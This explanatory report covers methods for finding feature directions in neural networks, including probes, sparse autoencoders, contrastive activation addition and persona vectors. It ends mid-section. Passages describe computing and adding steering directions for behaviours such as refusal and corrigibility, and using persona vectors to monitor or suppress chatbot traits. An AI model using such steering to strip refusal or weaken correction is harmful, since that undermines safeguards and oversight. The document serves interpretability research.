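# Contrastive and pairwise methods for identifying features in neural network representations

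## Features, directions and contrast pairs

Contrastive and pairwise methods are ways to find out what a neural network represents internally. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by computing a series of long lists of numbers, and the intermediate lists are not labeled with what they mean. A contrastive method takes two inputs that differ in one property, runs both through the network, and subtracts an intermediate list for one input from the corresponding list for the other. If part of the difference recurs across many such pairs, it is probably related to the property. Researchers have used this approach to look for representations of properties ranging from the gender of a pronoun to a chatbot's refusal of a request.

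### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an initial vector, an ordered list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer then revises these vectors. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes for an input at a given layer and token position. A ten-token sentence in a thirty-layer model therefore yields three hundred activations, and researchers who report a finding about "the activations" have selected which of these to use.

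A layer revises a vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step in essence as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term mostly brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term comes from a small network (a multi-layer perceptron) that works on each position by itself. Interpretability researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles associated with the AI company Anthropic, describes each part of a layer as reading from the stream and then writing its result back by addition. If layer 5 adds a certain vector whenever the subject of a sentence is plural, that vector is still in the sum at layer 20, unless some layer in between has cancelled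 it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why we shouldn't expect each number in a residual stream vector to have its own meaning. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that read it, we get an identical model in which all the coordinates have changed. So we have no more reason to expect a meaning from a single coordinate than from any linear combination of coordinates. The individual numbers inside the MLP, called *neurons*, are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. But a single neuron can still respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in an image classifier that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats.

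### Features as directions

The usual solution is to look for *directions*, which are patterns across all the numbers in the vector. The reading of an activation $h$ along a direction $d$ is their dot product, calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers of the two vectors and adding up the results. The reading is large and positive if $h$ extends far along $d$, zero if the two are perpendicular, and negative if $h$ points the other way.

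From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as grammatical number or language. Nearly all contrastive work assumes that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues write an activation as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_1$ is the direction of the first feature and $x_1$ is how strongly that feature is present. The assumption only covers how the network represents a feature, so computing the feature can still be complicated. Recognising sarcasm, for example, may take many layers of nonlinear processing. The assumption is reasonable because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product with its input, so it can pick up anything that lies along a direction in a single step.

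This assumption is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that networks represent some of their features this way. The strong version looks false because some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features represented as directions. To address these problems, Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the model, the location within it and the dataset.

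Even a good direction may have a limited range. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah, even though scaling leaves the direction of the activations unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can change from one layer or language to another.

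### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from an activation vector $h$. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Training searches for a direction $w$ and a cut-off $b$ that classify the labelled examples correctly.

Success depends heavily on which property the researcher tests for. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of Othello games that represented the board along directions distinguishing "my" stones from "your" stones. Linear probes for this contrast reached 99% accuracy. The researchers had first tried probes for black versus white stones, which reached only 62–75%, a result that on its own looks like evidence that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

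A probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates presence with use. Testing for use requires an intervention such as *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic amplified a direction connected with the Golden Gate Bridge inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

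The best direction for reading a feature is not, in general, the best one for writing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) illustrates this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. Suppose cat is (1, 0) and happy is (1, 1). The probe that reads cat without interference from happy is (1, −1), which gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. But this probe equals twice cat minus happy, so steering with it makes the activation both more cat-like and less happy.

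Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn more generally, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that support for a claim about a difference between activations need not carry over to a probe, or vice versa. The two have the same number of entries but are different kinds of object. If one rewrites all activations in new coordinates with a matrix $A$, a difference $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same readings.

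### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so somebody has to think of the property beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works without labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train to take an activation apart and put it back together:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z$$

The first formula, the *encoder*, turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$ of *latents*. This list is usually several times longer than $h$, because models may well store more features than they have dimensions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an ordinary SAE's latents are never negative. The second formula, the *decoder*, multiplies each latent's value by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called the latent's dictionary direction, and adds up the results to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$. The decoder often adds a constant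 offset as well.

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the latents, which makes them sparse by pushing most of them to zero on any given input. Training could lower this penalty without making the latents sparser by shrinking every latent and lengthening every dictionary direction to compensate, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one, as Barez and colleagues explain.

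A latent in an ordinary SAE can be zero or positive but never negative. So if a network has one direction with male on one side and female on the other, no single latent can cover both sides.

### The trouble with the word "feature"

Some papers use "feature" for something other than a property of the input. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) follows the common practice of using it for a unit of an SAE; this report calls these units "latents" instead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task) among the things called features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level at which to understand a network.

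*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on philosophers' distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation, the thing inside the system that does the representing, and its *content*, the thing outside that it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both, which causes some confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. This makes the statement "features are directions" true by definition, so no experiment can test it. Similarly, calling a latent "the coffee feature" assumes that it responds to coffee and to nothing else, which ought to be a finding.

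Even researchers who use "feature" to mean the content represented struggle to say which properties count. Elhage and colleagues consider including any function of the input, but that would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". Including only properties humans understand would exclude anything a protein-folding network might discover that chemists haven't. They lean towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct list of features. SAEs of different sizes split the same activations into coarser or finer pieces, and the right level of detail may depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

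### The contrast pair

A *contrast pair* is two inputs that are meant to differ in one property and agree in everything else, such as "The manager said he was late" and "The manager said she was late." To compare them, we run both through a model and record the activation at the pronoun in the same layer. The *difference vector* is the "he" activation minus the "she" activation. (In a model that reads from left to right, the difference at "manager" would be exactly zero, because the pronoun comes later.) If activations are sums of features, whatever the two sentences share, such as the manager and the past tense, appears in both sums and cancels out.

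Subtracting the model's representation of "she" from its representation of "he" doesn't exactly isolate gender, because the words also differ in length and in whatever else the model has learned about them. So researchers collect many pairs, with other words and other sentences, and estimate a *contrast direction* from all the difference vectors. The simplest way is to average them.

Finding a feature direction from the differences between paired examples is a method that predates the transformer. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied it to word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. They took ten gender pairs, such as she/he, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender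 Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, applied the method to words in whole sentences. They sampled news sentences containing words like "he", replaced each such word with its opposite, and subtracted the vectors that the language model ELMo computed for the two words. One direction again explained notably more of the variation than the others, though the gap was smaller than in fixed embeddings. No direction stood out in this way for the vectors of random words.

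*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) describes a weaker and a stronger version of the hope behind these methods. The weaker is that every pair's difference lies along the same direction but varies in length, and the stronger is that every pair differs by the same vector. Both require more than a linear probe needs to work, because a probe can separate the "he" sentences from the "she" sentences even when the difference vectors point in quite different directions.

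Some features have no natural contrast pairs. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge has no clear counterpart, and the Spanish noun *mesa* (table) is feminine with no masculine equivalent. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) therefore compared groups of nouns. They put about 6,000 Spanish nouns, half masculine and half feminine, into the same neutral sentence templates and subtracted one group's average embedding from the other's. The templates hold the context fixed, as a pair would, but the nouns still differ in meaning, and only averaging can cancel those differences.

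### Three claims

People who work with contrast pairs tend to slide between three claims:

1. Contrast pairs are a good way to find the direction of a feature.
2. The network stores the property as a *signed axis*, one direction whose positive and negative sides stand for two opposed values.
3. The two ends of an axis that a researcher has found have opposite meanings.

The claims are about different things (a method, a network, and the interpretation of a result), so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A toy case with two-number activations illustrates this. In network A, a mention of a man adds (1, 0), a mention of a woman adds (0, 1), and a mention of a person of unstated gender adds nothing. Network A therefore has two *one-sided detectors*, directions that are active when something is present and inactive otherwise. Network B has a signed axis for gender. Every mention of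 a person adds (½, ½), and gender then shifts the total by (½, −½) for a man and by (−½, ½) for a woman.

Both networks represent "he" as (1, 0) and "she" as (0, 1), so the difference vector is (1, −1) in each. A probe along this vector separates the pronouns perfectly in both A and B. Steering also works in both, since subtracting (1, −1) from a "he" activation gives exactly a "she" activation. The vector therefore passes the usual tests in both networks, but the results don't distinguish A from B. A person of unstated gender would distinguish them, because the activation is (0, 0) in one network and (½, ½) in the other, but a he/she pair doesn't include such a person.

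In network A, the pairs also yield an axis with male at one end and female at the other, although the network stores no such axis. Opposite meanings at the ends of a direction are therefore not evidence of signed storage. A direction can also separate two groups well without their meanings being opposite. Pairs of French sentences and their English translations may give a direction that separates the two languages very well, but English is not the opposite of French, and the pairs give no basis for predicting where a German sentence would fall along that direction. Even if network B stored gender on a perfect signed axis, a researcher whose "he" sentences all happened to be about football could get a direction that was partly about football.

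## How a direction is computed from paired examples

To keep football out of a gender direction, we need the two sentences in each pair to share a topic, so that both are about football or neither is. We also have to choose a layer and a token position before we can subtract the activations and average the differences.

The method grew out of word analogies. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in word embeddings the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used such steps to edit embeddings, aiming to place "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she" while keeping the definitional link between "man" and "father". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for directions inside image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In 2023 Turner and colleagues subtracted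 the activations of two prompts in the language model GPT-2-XL and steered the model with the difference, but the technique did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs instead of one to reduce noise. Its procedure, *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), is a good one to follow step by step.

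### Pairs, position and layer

A CAA pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. In one example, the question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like, and the answers are A for yes and B for no. The positive prompt is the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes), and the negative prompt ends with the other letter.

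Panickssery and colleagues record the activation at the letter, the first position where the two prompts differ. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies CAA at the last token, on the more general grounds that attention has by then brought in information from all the preceding text.

The pairs also differ in whether the answer letter is A or B, which is irrelevant to the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter, but separation by behaviour only appeared about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, it was absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. If the corrigible answer is always A, the "corrigibility" direction is partly a direction for the letter A. Making the corrigible answer A in half the questions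 and B in the other half cancels the letters in the average.

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues computed a separate vector for each one, added it to or subtracted it from the activations there, and measured how much the answers to 50 held-out questions changed. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. This procedure selects the best layer for steering, which may not be the layer where a probe reads the property most accurately.

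### Subtracting and averaging

Write $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the two activations of pair $i$, and $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for their difference vector. With $n$ pairs, the *mean difference* is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

Suppose activations have just three coordinates, which stand for the property we care about, the topic, and the sentence length. (Real coordinates are never so tidy, but the arithmetic is the same.) We have two pairs:

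- (2, 5, 1) and (0, 5, 0), with difference (2, 0, 1)
- (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), with difference (2, 0, 1)

The two pairs have different topics, 5 and 1, but the sentences within each pair share a topic, so topic cancels. Length doesn't cancel because the positive sentence is longer in both pairs. If we add an equal number of pairs in which the positive sentence is shorter, with difference (2, 0, −1), the mean difference becomes (2, 0, 0). Adding more pairs like the first two would leave the mean at (2, 0, 1).

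The average no longer reflects length, although the difference within each pair still does. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates particle-physics data, warns that the responses of single pairs can be large and still cancel in the mean. The absence of an unwanted difference from the average therefore does not show that the individual pairs lack it.

The mean difference also doesn't depend on which positive example goes with which negative one. A sum of differences is a difference of sums, so

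$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^- = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the two classes. *Selective Steering* (2026) defines its direction this way from the start, as the mean over a positive set of prompts minus the mean over a negative set, and then rescales it to length one.

Averaging discards the pairing, but using pairs ensures that the two classes match in everything the members of a pair share. In the example, each topic occurs once among the positive sentences and once among the negative ones. A researcher who collected the two classes separately might get positive sentences with topic 5 and negative sentences with topic 1, and the resulting direction would be (2, 4, 1), which is mostly topic. Two unpaired groups with the same mix of topics would work as well as the pairs.

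Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is optimal in one respect. Suppose we want a single vector $v$ that, added to each negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert d - \mathbb{E}[d]\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbb{E}[d] - v\rVert^2.$$

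The choice of $v$ does not affect the first part, and the second is zero exactly when $v$ is the mean difference. But the theorem concerns moving activations onto their partners, not isolating a property. In the two original pairs, (2, 0, 1) has zero error but still contains length.

### When the pairing changes the answer

Pairing does matter for judging how uncertain the mean difference is. Along any one coordinate, the variance of the estimate is

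$$\frac{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2 - 2c}{n},$$

where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances within the two classes and $c$ is the covariance between partners. Well-matched partners vary together, which makes $c$ large and the uncertainty small. We can see the effect by swapping partners in the example. Matching (2, 5, 1) with (0, 1, 0), and (2, 1, 1) with (0, 5, 0), gives the differences (2, 4, 1) and (2, −4, 1). Their mean is still (2, 0, 1), but the topic entry is now an average of 4 and −4 with a standard error of 4, whereas with the correct partners it was zero in both pairs. Neither calculation raises any alarm about length, which is off by the same amount every time.

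The pairing also matters for methods that look at how the difference vectors are spread out. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues' representation engineering (2023) applies it to difference vectors, and *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes two versions. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its members, which leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. These average to zero, so the first principal component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

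$$\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2.$$

The other version applies PCA to the $d_i$ directly. Standard PCA routines first subtract the mean of their input, which here is the mean difference, so the components capture only how the $d_i$ vary around it.

To compare the versions, take four pairs: the original two, plus (2, 5, 0)/(0, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 0)/(0, 1, 1), which differ by (2, 0, −1). The calculations give quite different directions:

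| Calculation | Direction it finds |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | property |
| First principal component of the differences, average kept | property |
| First principal component of the differences, average subtracted | sentence length |
| First principal component of all eight activations | topic |

Subtracting the average difference before running PCA removes the property, because it is the only thing all the differences have in common. Im and Li observe the same problem in an ideal dataset where every pair differs by the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so there is no first principal component. If we keep the average, PCA does well here but depends on correct partners. With the swapped partners from above, it returns the topic.

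PCA also does not determine which end of the direction is positive, since $v$ and $-v$ account for the same variance. To choose the sign, *EasySteer* projects both classes onto $v$ and replaces $v$ with $-v$ if the negative examples have the higher average.

Published comparisons of the mean with PCA disagree. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two gave similar vectors. Im and Li found that the mean usually steered better. On the corrigibility questions, they report that the positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component, and they conclude that the direction of greatest variance was not the direction of the behaviour. The answer letter is a plausible cause, because it differs in every pair and the difference changes sign whenever the correct answer moves from A to B.

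### Training a classifier instead

A logistic probe uses the same examples to learn a classifier. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i(w\cdot h_i + b)}\right),$$

where $t_i$ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. If training starts from zero with equally many examples in each class, the first step in $w$ goes exactly along the mean difference. Im and Li point out that later steps can depart from it considerably, especially when there are few examples.

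The later steps depart from it because a classifier also takes account of the variation within each class. When both classes have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Suppose the mean difference is (2, 0, 1) as before, and within each class the property has a variance of 1 and the length a variance of ¼, with all three coordinates independent. Then $w$ is proportional to (2, 0, 4). The probe gives length more weight than the property because length varies less within each class, even though the property accounts for most of the mean difference. This makes (2, 0, 4) better than the mean difference for telling individual examples apart. *Selective Steering* describes the mean difference as the direction that maximally separates the classes, which is right only if "separates"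 refers to the distance between the two averages.

In practice the two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion it averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in harder cases like this because it optimises class separation. I am reluctant to extend that advice from classification to steering, because in the toy example the direction that classifies better also contains more of the wrong property.

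### Concept activation vectors

Some concepts are easy to illustrate but hard to pair. It is simple to collect photographs of striped things, but there is no obvious stripeless version of a zebra. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the concept's examples with random images. They train a linear classifier to tell the activations of, say, striped images from those of random ones, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This is a *concept activation vector* (CAV). Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, give one version of the training objective:

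$$\sum_i \max\left\{0,\; 1 - t_i(w\cdot h_i + b)\right\},$$

plus a penalty on large weights. Examples that are already on the correct side by a sufficient margin contribute nothing, so those near the boundary largely determine the direction.

Kim and colleagues also proposed *relative* CAVs, which take their negative examples from a rival concept instead of a random sample. For stripes, they used pooled images of dots and meshes as the negatives. This choice changes what the vector represents. Suppose three coordinates represent stripes, dots and being a close-up of a texture, and that striped images are (1, 0, 1), dotted images (0, 1, 1) and random images (0, 0, 0). For simplicity, we compute each direction as a difference of means. Stripes against random images give (1, 0, 1), which includes the close-up coordinate. Stripes against dots give (1, −1, 0), which removes the close-up coordinate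 but puts dots at the negative end. An image's position along this second direction shows whether it is more striped than dotted, not whether it is striped.

Random examples also make the result vary from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. A classifier will also return a vector even for a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training many CAVs, typically 500, with different random examples and testing whether they behave consistently. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains 30 by default, keeps the concept's examples fixed, and compares the results with CAVs trained to separate random images from other random images. These tests detect instability that comes from the random set, but they can miss a bias in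 the concept's examples. If all the striped examples happen to be close-ups, every run will share that bias and the results will look stable.

A CAV alone is only a probe, so Kim and colleagues add a test of whether the concept affects the network's output. For an image with activation $h$ and a class score $s_k(h)$, they compute the slope $\nabla s_k(h)\cdot v$, which is how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activation moves slightly towards stripes. The network's score for that concept is the share of zebra images with a positive slope. Labroo and colleagues adapted this test to neural networks that mark spoken English, where a speaker's first language should not affect the mark. They found that the ease of recovering a concept from the activations was not a reliable sign that it influenced the mark.

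### Persona vectors

All these methods require someone to assemble the examples. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a handwritten dataset and used GPT-4 to generate the ones for refusal and hallucination. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated more of this work to compute *persona vectors*, directions for a chatbot's character traits. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their pipeline requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The pipeline uses this description to obtain one group of activations with the trait and one without it, and the persona vector is the difference between the two means.

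The final calculation is therefore the same as in CAA. The main change is that a researcher can get a direction for a new trait by writing a sentence about it. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, which is useful when further training has introduced it by accident. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector. But the vector also captures any other average difference between the two groups. If the examples with the trait also tend to be longer or more emotional, the vector will partly reflect length or emotion, as it did with length in the worked example.

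A follow-up study used the same pipeline for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. It extracted a separate vector for each end of every dimension, ten in all, rather than assuming, for example, that the introversion vector is the negative of the extraversion vector.

### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

None of these procedures defines what it means for two inputs to differ in only one property. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a definition for the last step of a language model, where the model turns its final activation into a prediction. The model has an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. If $\lambda$ is the final activation, the probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$.

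Park and colleagues define a *concept* as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation, such as the language of the output or the gender of the person it describes. They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, written male⇒female, so that the sign of a direction shows which value it points toward. A *counterfactual pair* is two outputs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". The concept has a linear representation $\bar\gamma$ among the output vectors if subtracting the first output's vector from the second's, as in $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, gives a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$ for every such pair.

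This definition makes $\bar\gamma$ a probe. Dividing the probabilities of the two words gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\left(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\right) = \alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. So the same direction governs the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man". Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had used the same subtraction to explain classifiers. To find out why a model decided that a biography described a dentist rather than an accountant, they subtracted the output weights for "accountant" from those for "dentist" and kept only the part of the activation along the result. In an ordinary trained probe, by contrast, correlations in the data can get into the direction. If French texts were disproportionately about men,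 a gender probe could learn to use French as a clue, and the direction from word pairs would not.

Park and colleagues define a second direction, $\bar\lambda$, in the activation space, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Switching from one context to the other must change the probability of the target concept but not of any concept that is *causally separable* from it. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable. Park and colleagues prove that adding $\bar\lambda$ to an activation raises the probability of the target concept without affecting separable ones, so $\bar\lambda$ is the direction for steering and $\bar\gamma$ is the direction for reading.

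How the two are related depends on how we measure angles, and here the model gives no guidance. Rewriting the final activations in new coordinates, and the output vectors to match, leaves every prediction the same but changes the angles between the output vectors. So the ordinary cosine between two concept directions has no guaranteed meaning. Park and colleagues propose to measure angles in such a way that causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call a dot product with this property a *causal inner product*. To find one, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are statistically independent. Learning that the word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leaves a whole family of possibilities, and they use the simplest:

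$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v.$$

This is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions, then taking the usual dot product. Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle for choosing this member of the family over the others. Its practical advantage is that $\bar\lambda$ becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, so one can build a steering vector from pairs of words without finding prompts that differ in exactly one respect.

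"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, including verb forms, capitalisation, gender and pairs of languages. For each pair of words, it estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked how well the held-out difference aligned with it. For every concept except thing⇒part, the held-out differences aligned with the direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed only from single words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male⇒female direction did not separate them. Adding the male⇒female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

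The definition has a narrow scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that it requires pairs of single tokens, and no such pair stands for truthfulness. The paper adds that one pair can correspond to several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender and in rank in a pack of cards. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

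A more basic worry is that the perpendicular directions may not be informative. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* claims that the orthogonality in both of these papers appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This is plausible because two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so unrelated directions should be nearly perpendicular. Rescaling the space also removes much of the structure that would otherwise make them overlap.

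Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested the framework on all 28 pairings of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using translated words as approximate counterfactual pairs. Most pairings had a consistent direction, though it was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish than for English and French. Under the causal inner product, most directions that had no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues concede that this can happen in any high-dimensional space after rescaling, so they rely on the exceptions, which tended to involve linguistically similar languages and are better evidence than the near-zero values. We have to leave out comparisons between directions that share a language, because the shared language itself makes them overlap. English⇒French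 and English⇒German both subtract the English vectors, so they would have a cosine of ½ even if the three languages' vectors were perpendicular and equally long.

### Reading a difference vector as words

The output vectors can also help identify what a difference vector contains. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) takes the difference $\Delta h$ between the activations of two prompts at some layer, computes its dot product with every word's output vector, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. Researchers had long applied this technique, called the *logit lens*, to single activations, and had also applied it to differences. Tuomi made the subtraction a systematic method for tracing a distinction through a model's layers and positions.

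His main example uses the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At the middle layers, the logit lens returns the same uninformative words for both prompts, such as "not", "more" and "made", which cancel in the subtraction. From layer 8 on, the positive end of the difference yields words like "crispy", "delicious" and "flavor", and by layer 20 the negative end yields "grooming" and "Paw".

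Tuomi has three rules for building the pairs:

- **Shared opening.** The difference should come several tokens into the text. The first token's activation in Phi-2 is about twenty times as long as the others, so even a mismatched capital letter there can swamp the rest.
- **Same current word.** Both prompts should have the same word at the position where we read the activations. When Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture, and one prompt ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", word endings such as "-ly" and "-ers" dominated the list until the last few layers.
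- **Same expected next word.** At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model expects "is" in both cases, and the difference yields general words about places and money. One token later the expected words differ, and the list consists of answers such as "Tokyo" and "yen".

Even a carefully chosen pair can differ in several ways. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet and temperature, and found that the difference between the "hot dog" and "cold dog" activations had a large component along each. He then moved the "cold dog" activation towards the "hot dog" one along these directions and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted from animal words to food words, on a scale from 0 to 1. At layer 20, the shift was 0.03 for edibility alone, 0.01 for being a pet alone and 0.98 for the two together. Temperature had no effect. Tuomi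 could not have distinguished the irrelevant property from the two that mattered only in combination by measuring a single number along the difference vector.

His remedy is to subtract several baselines ("cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog") in turn from "hot dog" and average the five differences. Anger and age each occur in only one baseline, so averaging shrinks them, while the food meaning is present in every difference. Averaging $N$ differences also reduces unrelated noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. At the token "dog", the highest-ranked food word rose from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia-1.4B and from rank 60 to rank 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But averaging can't remove anything that sets the target apart from all the baselines. None of them contains the word "hot", so heat remains along with food, and only the separate test of the temperature direction rules it out as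 a cause of the prediction.

A list without food words doesn't show that the model lacks the information. A linear probe trained on ordinary food and animal nouns classified the "dog" of "hot dog" as food with near certainty in all three models, including Qwen, where the difference vector gave no clear food word at that position. The listed words are also less stable than the distinction behind them. Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in their random starting values and found that all five made the same distinction, but their top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.08.

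## One signed axis or two separate detectors

A difference vector gives the position of one activation relative to another. To find out what a network stores, we also need to know where both activations lie relative to an input that has neither value. In the toy examples, "he" minus "she" was (1, −1) both in network A, which has one-sided detectors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in network B, which has a signed axis. If we move network B's zero point to a person of unstated gender, as in network A, the ends of its axis are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the difference is still (1, −1).

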